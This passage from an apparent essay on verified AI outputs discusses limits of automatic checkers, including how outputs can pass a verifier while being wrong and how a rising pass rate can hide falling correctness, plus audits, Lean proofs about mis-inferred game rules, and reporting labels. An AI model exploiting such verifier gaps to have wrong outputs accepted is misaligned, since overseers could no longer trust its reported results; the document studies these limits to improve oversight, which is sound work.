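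The general proof works the same way. Let R be 1 for an output that the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct output. Many different versions of c are then compatible with the same R, including one in which every accepted output is correct. Since c plays no part in producing the record, the record has the same probability distribution under all of them. This remains true even if the record includes the model's weights and the exact probability of every output. Three limits follow:

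- *Detection*: an alarm based on the record goes off as often when there are no accepted errors as when there are some.
- *Identification*: even if we know that some accepted outputs are wrong, no method based on the record can guarantee the right label for a given one. For any method and any accepted output, there is a compatible version of c under which the method is wrong at least half the time.
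- *Control*: no correction to training based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct outputs, because the two groups could be the other way round.

More draws from the same search don't help, since they only add verdicts from the same check.

A rising pass rate can mislead. Suppose the share of outputs that pass grows from 50% to 80%, while the share of passing outputs that are wrong grows from 10% to 50%. Outputs that pass and are correct then fall from 45% to 40% of the total, but the record shows only the rise in the pass rate.

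A person who reads the record may well spot a program that handles only ten numbers, but they do so using knowledge of what the program is for, which the verdicts don't contain. A language-model judge likewise relies on assumptions from its training about what users usually want. The theorem allows any definition of correctness that the verdicts don't contradict, including absurd ones, so it rules out guarantees but not good guesses. These can be very useful in practice, but someone has to test them against outside information before relying on them.

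An *audit* supplies that information by checking whether a particular accepted output is correct, which rules out every version of c that disagrees with the result. If 5% of the passing outputs are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong output. The human review of the 44 OEIS conjectures was an audit. In Moya and colleagues' training experiments, auditing only some of the responses reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses.

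The auditor needs better information than the check uses. To find a specification gap, the auditor has to know what the user wants, or ask. The choice of outputs to examine also matters, because a random sample of passing programs can understate the error rate among the fastest ones, as in the speed-ranking example.

### Valid proofs about the wrong rules

The same problem arises when the property concerns something outside mathematics, because the formal statement then needs a description of the world. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built a system that plays an unfamiliar video game, infers its rules, writes them in Lean and proves theorems about them. They tested it on two levels of a puzzle game in which a block has to reach an exit within a budget. An exhaustive search of the game program had found that winning took at least 19 units on one level and 36 on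 the other. They set the budgets to 18 and 35, which made both levels impossible.

In all six runs, the system produced a proof that no sequence of moves wins within the budget, and Lean's kernel accepted every proof. However, the proofs applied to the inferred rules, which did not always match the game. In two runs, the rules excluded moves that the game allows, so the minimum budget needed to win came out as 20 instead of 19 and as 47 instead of 36. One set of rules omitted the block's ability to collect fuel by growing onto it. The other limited the range of shots because the system had misinterpreted a shot that an obstacle had stopped. Both runs still correctly concluded that the level was impossible within its budget.

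The system stops playing whenever one of its rules contradicts an earlier observation, so the wrong rules had to fit what it had seen so far. Further analysis of its record therefore couldn't guarantee a correction. Pan and colleagues then told these two runs only that a cheaper win existed. Within four more attempts, both runs corrected the rule responsible and proved new bounds that matched the game.

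Matching the right number wasn't a complete test either. Pan and colleagues later compared the steps of each proof with the game program. Five of the six proofs held for the real game, some after repairs or additions. The sixth came from a run that had reported the correct cost of 19, so checking only the final answer wouldn't have caught its errors. The proof's rules let the block collect fuel where the game doesn't, and they missed a refund.

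### A defence of the word

A check that runs automatically has advantages even if its stated property is imperfect. First, others can repeat it. *Formal Conjectures* leaves each frozen version of its benchmark unchanged and puts corrections in the next one, so two teams that use the same version have attempted the same statements, including the faulty ones.

People can also inspect a formal statement without reading the proof, which may run to a thousand lines. The statement is often only a few lines long, plus the definitions it uses. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, the Lean version of the proof used the repository's existing statement with only technical changes. Readers could therefore see that the result covers two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem.

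Writing the statement before the search begins helps because nobody can then adjust it to fit the proof, though the statement may still be wrong. Formal proofs of statements already in the repository confirmed two other major results of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem.

Finally, people can repair a written property, and every later search benefits. The 291 fixes are evidence of many errors, but also of a process that finds and removes them.

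Pan and colleagues tested how much a proof helps to find a faulty assumption. They put one wrong rule into a correct model of the game and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move for which the model's prediction was wrong. On the easier level, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when given the rules and the proof, and in 29 when also given a list of the rules that the proof used. Telling it which rule was wrong raised this only to 30. On the harder level, the three figures were 1, 3 and 5 out of 21, so the list helped less when the error was hard to reach in play.

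These are good reasons to prefer a verifiable objective when one is available. They support the claim that checking is automatic and, for an exact checker, that it is sound. They also make fidelity easier to examine, but someone still has to examine it. This limits large searches, because computers can check thousands of outputs in the time a specialist needs to compare one statement with its source.

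### What a fuller label would report

A more informative label would name the property, the check and the evidence about the intent separately. For AlphaProof Nexus's work on the OEIS conjectures, most of this information is available from Adamczewski:

| What to report | AlphaProof Nexus on the OEIS conjectures |
|---|---|
| Stated property | 492 Lean statements, each of which the system could prove or disprove |
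| Origin of the statements | A Gemini-based agent wrote them from the OEIS text |
| Check | SafeVerify |
| What a pass implies | The proof settles the Lean statement, barring a bug in the checking software |
| Statements attempted and resolved | 492 and 44 |
| Cost | By the developers' estimate, about $10 per solved conjecture, and up to about $50 for the hardest few |
| Comparison with the intent | A person reviewed all 44 and found no misformalisation |
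| Public evidence | The repository contains 38 of the proofs |

The numbers of conjectures attempted and reviewed matter as much as the number solved. The phrase "44 verified solutions" would be equally true if nobody had compared any statement with its source, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether anyone had. The cost is less informative than a search budget because it excludes the conjectures the system failed to solve and doesn't give the number of candidate proofs.

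For a partial test suite, the label should also include the share of passing programs that fail separate tests, measured with the same generator and search budget, and whether the generator had access to the original tests. For a learned scorer, the closest equivalent is the quality of its top-ranked outputs, as judged by people or an exact check, at the budget used in the search.

A short label can avoid the confusion. Barreto's first result on problem 728 could have been labelled "Lean proof of one reading; intended reading unclear", so that readers knew which question remained open. The forum reached much the same judgement when it counted the proof as partial.
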